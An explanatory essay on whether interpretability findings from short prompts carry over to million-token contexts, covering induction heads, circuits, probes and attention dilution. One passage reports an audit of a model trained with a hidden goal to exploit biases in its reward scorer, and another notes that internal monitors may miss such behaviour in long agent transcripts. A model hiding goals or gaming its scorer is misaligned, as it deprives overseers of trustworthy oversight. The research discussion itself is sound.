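# Do short-prompt interpretability findings hold for language models reading a million tokens?

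## How a language model reads its prompt, and how short the studied prompts are

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. In language models, researchers have found components that copy names, components that continue repeated phrases, and internal signals that track a concept such as Texas. They found most of these using prompts of a sentence or two. But developers sell models that accept a million tokens at once, and it is not obvious that a mechanism found on thirteen words still does the same job at that length. To see why it might or might not, we need to know how a model gets from its prompt to the next word.

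### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The software developer Simon Willison estimates that a million tokens is about 700,000 words, or seven novels. The model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine each token's probability of coming next. To write a paragraph, the model chooses a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The context length is the number of tokens in the text at a given step, and the context window is the largest context length the model's developer offers.

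Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and a stack of layers then updates it. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both take the current vector as input and add their output to it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

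The model predicts the next token only from the vector at the last position. If the answer to a question is 900,000 tokens back, only attention can move it to that position, though it may take several hops through the positions in between.

### What one attention head computes

An attention head uses learned matrices to turn the residual stream at each position into three smaller vectors. The query belongs to the token now being processed and encodes what kind of earlier token would be relevant. The key encodes what an earlier token offers for matching, and the value holds the information that token will pass on if it matches. For the current position *i* and any position *j* up to and including *i*, with queries and keys of *d* numbers each, the head computes

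$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

An attention head first computes attention scores from queries and keys, which determine where its information comes from. The softmax then makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the resulting attention weights sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and the output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. The value and output matrices determine what the head does with the information.

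The model uses the same learned matrices at position ten and at position one million. Length affects the computation through the attention sums, which have as many terms as there are tokens, and through how the model marks positions in the queries and keys. Before any testing, there is a decent case that mechanisms found in short prompts carry over to long ones, because the weights do not change, and an equally decent case that they do not, because the softmax divides attention among more tokens.

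### The cache, and why cost grows with the square of the length

In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay fixed once the model has computed them. Serving software stores them in a key-value cache, which grows in proportion to the context length. The attention computation grows faster, because the model compares each token's query with its own key and every earlier one. A prompt of *T* tokens takes 1 + 2 + … + *T* = *T*(*T* + 1)/2 comparisons per head, which is 55 for ten tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

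*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper on interpretability at long lengths, lists several ways engineers have reduced the memory and computation that long prompts require. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache. FlashAttention computes exact attention in blocks, so it never holds the full table of weights in memory, although the number of comparisons stays quadratic. Some newer designs skip most of the comparisons by using sparse or linear attention. Interpretability researchers would like to examine the full table of attention weights, but an efficient implementation never produces it in one piece, and rebuilding it for a long prompt can take terabytes.

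### An induction head on ten tokens

The text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" has nine tokens, counting the full stop, and a good guess at the tenth is "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate the induction head, probably the best-known mechanism in interpretability. The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

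1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. Position 3, "sat", now also carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head works at position 9, the second "cat". Its query matches positions whose predecessor was "cat", and position 3 fits.
3. Position 3 gets a high attention score and, after the softmax, most of the weight.
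4. The value passed on from position 3 identifies the token "sat", and the head's output raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

As an invented example, if position 3 has a score of 5 and the other eight positions have 0, the weight on "sat" is e⁵/(e⁵ + 8), or about 0.95. Once "sat" is added as the tenth token, the same two heads promote "on", and the pattern continues through the sentence.

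Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, neither grammar nor phrases memorised in training can help. The rule applies to any pair of tokens and has no term for distance, but whether distance affects actual heads has to be measured.

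The paper's larger claim is that induction heads, including fuzzier versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning, here meaning that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones. The experiments followed 34 transformers through training and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. The evidence is causal for small attention-only models but, as the paper acknowledges, mostly correlational for large ones. The paper measures in-context learning by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th, in contexts of 512 tokens, which was long for the field but is about a two-thousandth of a million.

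Later work added causal evidence in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while the models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

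### Circuits, ablation, patching, probes and sparse autoencoders

The induction head and its partner form a small circuit, which is a set of connected model parts that together produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of a larger one. It describes how the model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The circuit also includes induction heads, but in a different role, where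 their output helps to signal that "John" is a repeat.

Ablation means switching a part off to see what behaviour is lost. The crude way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later parts rely on the output's usual level. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who and keeps the rest. A well-known problem with ablation is that a part can look dispensable when it is removed even if it matters a great deal in normal operation. Wang and colleagues ran into this when they removed the name movers and other heads that had been doing little took over the copying.

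In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an internal state from one run into the other. If the answer changes accordingly, the state carried the information that decides it. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a narrower version in which the copied state affects only chosen later parts of the model. They traced backwards from the output to the name movers, then to the heads that steer them.

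A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict some property, such as whether the user has made a harmful request. A trained probe takes little compute to run. If it predicts the property well, the information is present in the state, but the model may not use it.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal state from a large dictionary of units. A penalty keeps all but a few units inactive at any one token. Many of these units, called features, have a recognisable meaning, and researchers don't have to choose in advance which properties to look for. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where much of this work appeared, published such a decomposition of a one-layer transformer in October 2023.

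By 2025 the method had grown into circuit tracing. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate a model's MLPs, then draw an attribution graph, which maps how features raised or lowered one another on the way to a particular output. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with a dictionary of 30 million features. The graphs take the attention weights as given and do not explain them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and illustrate it with induction. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It does not show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it, which is how induction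 works.

### How long the studied prompts are

| Study | Model | What the model had in front of it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | 9 words |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | the Aunt Sally text | 12 words |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | the Mary and John sentence | 13 words |
| Lindsey and colleagues | a model with a trained-in hidden goal | a question about law schools and most of the reply | about 50 words |
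| Olsson and colleagues | 34 transformers | ordinary text | 512 tokens |
| Rosser and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | a planted sentence to recall from a long text | up to 20,000 tokens |

The last row is the outlier, and it comes from a paper that criticizes the others for studying short prompts. Rosser and colleagues observe that many recent studies explicitly leave contexts above 100 tokens to future work, and they cite Lindsey and colleagues as one of three examples. Rosser and colleagues intend their own method for million-token contexts, but the retrieval experiments they report stop at 20,000 tokens, or 2% of that length.

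Researchers have practical reasons for studying short prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses indirect object identification on GPT-2 small, sensibly, because the right answer is a single token, the sentence varies along controlled dimensions, and there is earlier work to compare with. The tools also suit short prompts. To ablate an attention head by replacing its output with an average, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same template, one of 15, so that each position kept its grammatical role. It is hard to imagine an equivalent template for a code repository. Attribution graphs are also large, and Ameisen and colleagues report that the number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts. A person still has to interpret the graph after it is pruned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates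 that this takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and says that both the method and the way people interpret its results would have to improve to handle thousands of words.

Even among short prompts, a result from one prompt may not hold for another. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each of many indirect-object prompts in three models and finds no single circuit for the task. The circuit's structure changes systematically with the prompt's structure, although the variants fall into a small number of clusters. Since rearranging a sentence can change the circuit, adding several hundred thousand tokens before it may also do so.

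### The windows on offer, and who would need the findings there

Context windows grew quickly. Willison's log lists Claude 2.1 at 200,000 tokens in late 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1,048,576 a few months later, up from 30,720 for its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed in April 2025 with 1,047,576, and Meta claimed 10 million for Llama 4 Scout that same month. Rosser and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised in February 2026, treat a million as standard for frontier models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1M, a smaller release from January 2025, may have been more useful for interpretability because its weights are public and outsiders can examine its internals. Running the 7-billion-parameter version at full length needs at least 120 GB of graphics memory, and interpretability tools need more on top of that.

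People do use these long windows. Willison once gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 202,680 tokens of input, containing the complete code of one of his projects and a discussion thread about a proposed change, and asked it to implement the change. A coding agent that works for hours also builds up a long transcript of files, command output and its own earlier reasoning. Interpretability would be most useful for overseeing models in these cases, since a person is unlikely to read the whole transcript and the model's own account of its reasoning may be false.

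The model with the hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues studied had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training. The researchers found a feature that represents those biases. It was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried, but in only one when they presented the same questions and statements without the dialogue format. The feature gives an auditor a clear signal in these dialogues, each of which was a short question or statement with the reply about to begin. In an agent's transcript, the nearest dialogue marker may be tens of thousands of tokens back, and an auditor cannot tell from this result whether an inactive feature there means that the goal is absent or only that the marker is far away. Lindsey and colleagues warn that even on short prompts their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation.

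There are also signs that length changes what models do. Anthropic found that Claude 2.1 scored 27% when asked about one sentence buried in a very long text. The score rose to 98% when the testers began the model's answer for it with a line introducing the most relevant sentence. The attention heads could evidently reach the information, but the model mostly failed to use it until the wording changed. That model is three years old and its successors do far better on such tests, so these scores are little evidence about current systems. Rosser and colleagues offer a more direct hint, though from a small model. They searched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, at several context lengths, for heads that concentrate their attention on a few influential passages. The heads became harder to identify as the context grew, and the search picked out different heads at different lengths. They call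 for further research before anyone relies on this result, which could as easily come from a flaw in the search as from a change in the model.

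## What it means for a finding to hold at a longer length

Rosser and colleagues' search picked out different heads at different context lengths, which sounds like bad news for short-prompt findings. Whether it is depends on what those findings claim. Someone who says that the indirect-object circuit still holds at 100,000 tokens could mean any of four things:

- The same parts do the work. The heads that copied the name in the short prompt also copy it in the long one.
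- The model runs the same algorithm. It goes through the same steps to reach the name, whichever heads now carry them out.
- The same internal directions carry the same meaning. Models often represent a concept as a direction in the residual stream, so that a vector lying further along it signals the concept more strongly. The direction that marked a harmful request in a short prompt still marks one.
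- The same tool still reads the model correctly. An ablation or a probe that gave the right answer on short prompts gives the right answer on long ones.

The claim about tools concerns the researcher's instruments, and the others concern the model. Any of them can fail while another holds.

### Different parts, same algorithm

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the indirect-object circuit through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published snapshots each. In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday", weakened late in training just as a head six layers later took on more of that role. The model's performance on the tasks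 stayed roughly stable.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too, using path patching to measure how much of each step still ran through the expected type of head. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that deliver the answer. The shares did not shift sharply when individual heads dropped out. The claim that name movers deliver the answer would therefore have stayed true during training, even after a claim about one particular name mover had become false.

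Tigges and colleagues caution that they used simple tasks and one model family, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Unlike training, a longer prompt doesn't change the weights, so another head can take over a function only if it is already able to perform it. Some heads are, such as those that took over from the name movers in GPT-2 small.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the weights fixed and changed the input, which is closer to what happens when a prompt grows. In their main task, which was pure copying, the prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model must produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in Pythia's training data, plus a mixed control. For each condition, they ran an automated search that tests the connections between model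 parts and removes those that make little difference to the output.

The search returned different circuits for rarer and more common words. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 36.6% of all the connections found in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence of specialisation.

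The tests suggest that the circuits computed the same thing in each condition. Makou and colleagues took the connections that the search had selected for only one condition, added them to the connections common to all conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain on the condition for which the connections had been selected. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

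These tests are forgiving, but they can detect a real difference between two circuits. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a single token at the start of the prompt selects the rule. The model either copies from the prompt or ignores it and answers from a memorised table. They kept six models in which a separate ablation test had confirmed that the two rules rely on different parts of the model. In those six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

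In a side experiment on length, they cut the ten unrelated words, which shortened the prompt from 21 tokens to 11, and repeated the search in the 160-million-parameter model. The circuits found at the two lengths overlapped by 54%, yet each kept 96 or 97% of its accuracy on the other's prompts. This is the right kind of test for whether an algorithm survives a change of length, but the change here was only ten tokens. The search also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so it could miss a mechanism that uses the same connections at different places in the prompt.

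The same instability could explain why the heads Rosser and colleagues found changed with prompt length. To find out, someone would have to test the heads found at one length on prompts of the other length.

Circuits do not always pass this sort of test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built variants of several tasks, such as an indirect-object sentence with three people instead of two, and tried each variant's circuit on the others. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in only one direction. One mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. Circuit size could also be responsible. Makou and colleagues also saw uneven transfer in their copying task (92% one way and 72% the other in the largest model) and attributed it to the larger circuits containing most of the connections in the smaller ones.

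The two papers probably disagree because they changed different things. Makou and colleagues mostly replaced words, while the variants in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* included changes to sentence structure. A longer prompt can do either. Adding 50,000 tokens of unrelated prose is a bit like changing the filler words, but adding 50,000 tokens that mention forty more people is closer to setting a new task.

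### Same part, different signal, and same circuit, different reading

A head can also perform the same function while its internal signal changes. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, as Makou and colleagues summarise it, found that the same name-mover head can carry entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates. A diagram of the circuit would look the same for both templates, but a probe trained on the signal from one might fail on the other.

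Finally, the result can change with the test method, even when the model, the prompts and the circuit stay the same. Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all their conditions in two ways. The strict version kept only those connections intact. The looser version, which they say most circuit studies use, kept every outgoing connection of any part with at least one of them. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher in the looser version. If one researcher used the strict version on long prompts and another used the looser one on short prompts, the comparison would show a large drop in accuracy that had nothing to do with length.

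### The argument for expecting transfer

The case for expecting short-prompt findings to carry over has four premises.

1. *The weights are the same at every length.* This is plainly true of one model given two prompts. The objection is that the model people use on long prompts may not be the one that researchers studied. Developers often lengthen a context window by training further on longer sequences. MPT-30B-Instruct, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, describe it, first trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on 50 billion more in sequences of 8,192. A circuit found before the extra training belongs to a different set of weights.

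2. *The same weights run the same mechanism while the internal states stay in a familiar range.* A lot depends on the word "familiar". If it means similar to something the model met in training, the premise is false, because models learn many mechanisms and the input selects among them. The small transformers with two rules switch algorithms on a single token, and both rules are familiar from training. "Familiar" has to mean close to the states on the prompts where researchers found the mechanism. The premise is then fairly safe, but it covers fewer prompts.

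3. *Long prompts keep the internal states in that range.* The objections here are about what length does to the computation. The softmax divides attention among more tokens, the model has to represent larger distances between tokens, and more passages resemble the one the head needs. How much any of this matters is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from head to head.

4. *The tools read long runs as well as short ones.* Researchers mostly trained their probes and feature dictionaries, and computed their ablation averages, on short text. These may be badly calibrated for long text. Long runs can also be too expensive to analyse in full, so researchers use approximations, and the approximation may be what fails.

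If only the premise about tools is false, the finding is still true of the model, but researchers cannot confirm it. If another premise is false, the finding may still transfer. For example, long-context training may have taught a model to keep its induction heads working in states that no short prompt produces. Doubts about the premises weaken the default expectation that a finding transfers, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

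### A different algorithm, or the same one working less well

A change with length is qualitative if the model switches to a different algorithm, or if removing a part no longer affects the behaviour. It is quantitative if the model runs the same algorithm less reliably. Makou and colleagues found a related difference of degree. The circuits for rarer and more common words were interchangeable, but the model's prediction settled later for rarer words, 78 to 90% of the way through the layers compared with 61 to 72% for more common ones.

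The distinction matters for monitoring a model through its internals. A monitor built on the old circuit may only need a new threshold after a quantitative change, but after a qualitative one it may be reading a part of the model that is no longer involved in the behaviour.

Some changes are hard to classify as quantitative or qualitative. Suppose an induction head puts a weight of 0.9 on the right token in a short prompt and 0.05 in a long one. It still finds the right token and raises its logit, but only by about an eighteenth as much, and larger contributions from other parts of the model now decide the answer. The head's algorithm has not changed, so the change looks quantitative. But ablating the head no longer affects the answer, so by that test the change is qualitative. A researcher could set the weight back to 0.9 in the long prompt. If this restores the right answer, the rest of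 the circuit still works, and it makes more sense to call the change quantitative.

### Why test scores cannot decide the matter

Benchmarks are much easier to run than any of these experiments because they need no access to a model's internals, and the best-known early result on long prompts comes from one. Liu and colleagues gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the beginning or end and dropped when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower at its worst position than the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

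Later language models did not always show this U-shaped curve. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributed the weakness in the middle to training data, and reported that a 7-billion-parameter model largely lost it after training on questions about short segments of contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with recent text, and that on long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

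Scores at lengths near a million tokens rose quickly in 2026. Two tests are common. In MRCR, repeated requests are hidden in a long synthetic conversation, and the model must retrieve one specific instance (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). In GraphWalks, the model must search a graph whose nodes have meaningless names, which takes several steps. The scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement from September; *Section 6*, notes on Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview; and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, which gives Google's figure from November.

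| Model | Test | Context length | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 1M | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 1M | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 96.3% | OpenAI |
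| Claude Mythos Preview | GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 256K–1M | 80.0% | *Section 6* |
| Gemini 4 Neon | GraphWalks | 256K–1M | 95.2% | NDTV Profit |

These scores are strong evidence that models can use a million tokens, but much weaker evidence about how they do it. Pythia's performance stayed steady while its heads changed roles, so a model could score well at a longer length using different parts than it uses on short prompts. It could also use a different algorithm. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so GPT-6 Astra may have generated many tokens of reasoning before answering, whereas most short-prompt studies explain a single predicted token. The type of attention can differ too. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) claims that a model with sparse attention scored 92.6% at 4 million tokens on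 RULER, a long-context benchmark.

A low score also doesn't show that a mechanism has disappeared. Claude 2.1 did badly at finding a sentence buried in its prompt until testers wrote the start of its answer. In a task where the model must return the value stored under a random key, Liu and colleagues got nearly perfect scores by putting the question before the data as well as after it. The weights and data were the same, but the model may have used a different algorithm. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the model can mark the right entry as it processes the data only if the question comes first. The score alone doesn't show whether the model did this or its old algorithm worked better.

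Researchers have to look inside a model to find the mechanism behind a score, and outsiders cannot do this with the leading models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from that month, including Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. The developers have not published the weights of any of the eight.

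## Attention dilution: more tokens competing for the same weight

Attention dilution is the fall in a head's attention weight on a relevant token as the prompt gets longer. It follows from the softmax itself, so it can be worked out without looking inside any model. A head's attention weights sum to one, so every token added to the prompt reduces the weight on the others.

Suppose a head reads *n* tokens, and one relevant token outscores each of the others by the same margin *m*. Whatever the scores have in common cancels in the softmax, and the relevant token's weight is

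$$a = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + n - 1}.$$

The token gets half the weight when e^m equals *n* − 1, so the margin it needs is ln(*n* − 1).

| Context length | Margin needed for half the weight | Margin needed for 90% | Weight at a margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 0.3% |

A head with a margin of 8 puts almost all its attention on the target token in a short-prompt study and almost none at a million tokens, even though its scores are the same. But the required margin grows slowly with prompt length. A prompt 5,000 times as long needs a margin only 2.6 times as large, and a head trained on long text might learn a margin that large.

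### When the distractors are not all equal

Distractors in real text vary in score, and the highest-scoring ones take the most weight from the relevant token. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that if *k* distractors score within Δ of the relevant token, that token's attention weight is at most 1/(1 + *k*e^−Δ). If only 1,000 tokens in a million score within 2 of the relevant one, its weight is below 1%, even if the rest get none. A large code repository could easily contain that many near-matches for the line an attention head must retrieve.

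The highest distractor score also rises with context length, because more tokens mean more chances of a high score. In an invented example, distractor scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the relevant token scores 8 above their mean. Among 200 tokens, the best distractor typically scores about 5.5 above the mean, and the relevant token gets roughly two thirds of the weight. Among a million, the best distractor typically scores about 9.7 above the mean, about 32 distractors outscore the relevant token, and its weight falls to about 0.04%.

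Being outscored by other tokens is a different problem from dilution. A diluted token still has the highest score, so a sharper softmax would restore its weight. If other tokens score higher, a sharper softmax reduces the token's weight relative to theirs.

### The proof that attention must spread

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dilution is unavoidable once the context is long enough. If a head attends to *n* tokens and its highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, every weight lies between e^−δ/*n* and e^δ/*n*. With δ fixed, all the weights therefore shrink towards zero as *n* grows.

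The theorem's main step shows that a transformer's attention scores are bounded. It assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, and heads that apply an ordinary softmax to the whole prompt. Under these assumptions, the token vectors start in a bounded region. MLPs map one bounded region to another, and attention only takes weighted averages, so queries and keys, and therefore scores, stay bounded however long the prompt is. As a result, for any threshold above zero, there is a prompt length beyond which no token's weight exceeds it. The theorem doesn't cover heads that attend only to nearby tokens or heads that put all their weight on the highest-scoring token.

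Whether a million tokens is enough to rule out sharp attention depends on the spread, δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and a head with that spread could put at most 0.03% of its weight on any one token in a million. But the widest spread in that model was 14.78, which would allow up to 72%, and the 7-billion-parameter model had a spread of 32.74, which would allow almost 100%. Spreads may also grow over longer text. The theorem is correct, but at the context lengths now available it doesn't rule out sharp attention in the heads with the widest spreads.

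Their experiments show attention spreading much sooner. They trained a model with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 70.1% on 512 and 12.4% on 16,384. Sharpening the softmax at test time raised the last two figures only to 72.5% and 14.0%. The small gain suggests that dilution was a minor part of the failure. In a larger set, the runner-up is also closer to the maximum, so the head more often scores the wrong item highest. The attention weights in the first layer of Gemma 2B also became more even, as measured by their entropy, when the researchers lengthened a list whose maximum the model had to find.

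Other measurements fit the simple formula fairly well. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studies attention to a target one, two or three tokens back. A curve of the same form as the formula explains 91 to 94% of the variation in the reciprocal of the measured weight. Attention still peaks at the right token, but the peak gets lower. This is directly relevant to the first half of the induction mechanism, because a previous-token head attends to the token one position back. *LaPA²* (2025) finds that attention to a fixed prefix declines roughly as one over the length while a model writes.

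### Does a small weight mean a broken mechanism?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists crowding in the softmax among the reasons models' usable context is far smaller than their nominal window. GPT-6 Astra's high retrieval score near a million tokens is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim. Models must be able to compensate for the crowding somewhere between the attention weight and the answer.

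One way is through the values. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution does not necessarily change a layer's output. If the irrelevant tokens contribute nothing, the head's output shrinks but keeps its direction, and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, can undo the shrinkage. Distractors with sizeable values may also cancel each other out. Suppose the relevant token has the 0.3% weight from the table, and the values of the other million tokens are as long as its own but point in random directions. Their weighted average is then only about 0.1% as long as a single value, so the relevant token still contributes three times as much as the others combined. Later layers could amplify that signal, although in a real model it first joins a residual stream full of other information. Several heads could also write the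 same weak signal, and their outputs would add up.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues tested how much of this happens at close to a million tokens in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They turned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, into a retriever that reads thousands of short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, and generates the code of the one that answers a query. The model was trained on 256 documents at a time. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, and position numbers restart with each document. Adding documents therefore leaves the existing keys almost unchanged and doesn't increase any positional distance, which separates the effects of competition between tokens from those of position encoding.

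The table gives the median attention weight on the right document in the six heads of layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal, and how often the model's first answer was right. The scaled model multiplies its attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. The dense retriever is a version of the same base model that compares the query with one document at a time, so the documents don't compete for attention.

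| Documents | Approximate tokens | Weight on the right document | Correct | Weight, scaled model | Correct, scaled model | Correct, dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47,000 | 82% | 95.8% | 92% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 95,000 | 48% | 75.2% | 63% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 237,000 | 10% | 43.8% | 14% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 474,000 | 1.8% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 38.5% |
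| 10,000 | 948,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | about 17% | 20.2% |

Much of the fall in accuracy is unrelated to the softmax, because the dense retriever's accuracy also drops from 95.5% to 20.2%. Many of the added documents closely resemble right answers. The weight on the right document can evidently fall a long way before it matters. Between 500 and 1,000 documents, the unscaled model's weight nearly halved, but its accuracy fell no further than the dense retriever's. At a weight of 10%, the model trailed the retriever by only nine points. Below that, the mechanism broke down, and at 10,000 documents the model almost never answered correctly.

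The fixed-margin formula is also too optimistic. As the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, the ratio of the weight on the right document to the weight on all the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. The increase in documents accounts for a factor of 20, and a shrinking margin accounts for the remaining factor of 140. If the margin had stayed the same, the right document would have kept about 19% of the weight instead of 0.2%.

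The right document's highest score in these heads fell from 25.3 to 13.9. Its keys barely changed, so the query must have changed. The most likely explanation is that earlier layers had already diluted the information that layer 19 uses to build its query. If so, a circuit of several heads in sequence could fail at a shorter context length than the formula predicts for any one of them.

The right document's share of layer 19's attention output fell from 91% to 1%, but the total output shrank by only 36%, so the contributions from other tokens did not cancel out enough to help the model. At least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 51% of queries at 2,500 documents, but for only 8% at 10,000, so the heads did not make up for one another either. The 51% was somewhat higher than the share of queries for which the model gave the right code, which suggests that some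 information was present in individual heads and lost before the answer. This test is generous, though, because only one of the 16 heads has to succeed.

Gollapudi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second small model, and both models were handling far more documents than they had trained on. Without special training, Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial long-context model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same retrieval test. That is close to the dense retriever's result, so harder competition might explain most of the drop.

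Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, without retraining it, on finding one planted error in a banking log or a code repository. They averaged the attention weight on the relevant tokens over all heads and layers. In the banking task, this weight fell from 0.46 at 512 tokens to 0.04 at 9,560, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. The starting weight is surprisingly high for an average over every head, so the trend is more informative than the level. The decline is close to what we would expect if the relevant tokens' attention scores exceeded the others' by a fixed margin.

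They then tried to restore the lost weight by training the model for a few steps on the prompt itself, changing only the matrices that produce queries. At 9,560 tokens this raised the average weight to 0.25 and accuracy to 8.4%, which supports the view that dilution was part of the problem. But after the same training, the weight was nearly the same at 512 tokens (0.42) and 2,536 tokens (0.41), while accuracy still fell from 28% to 14.4%. The new queries could also have changed other behaviour, so these results don't isolate the effect of any one head.

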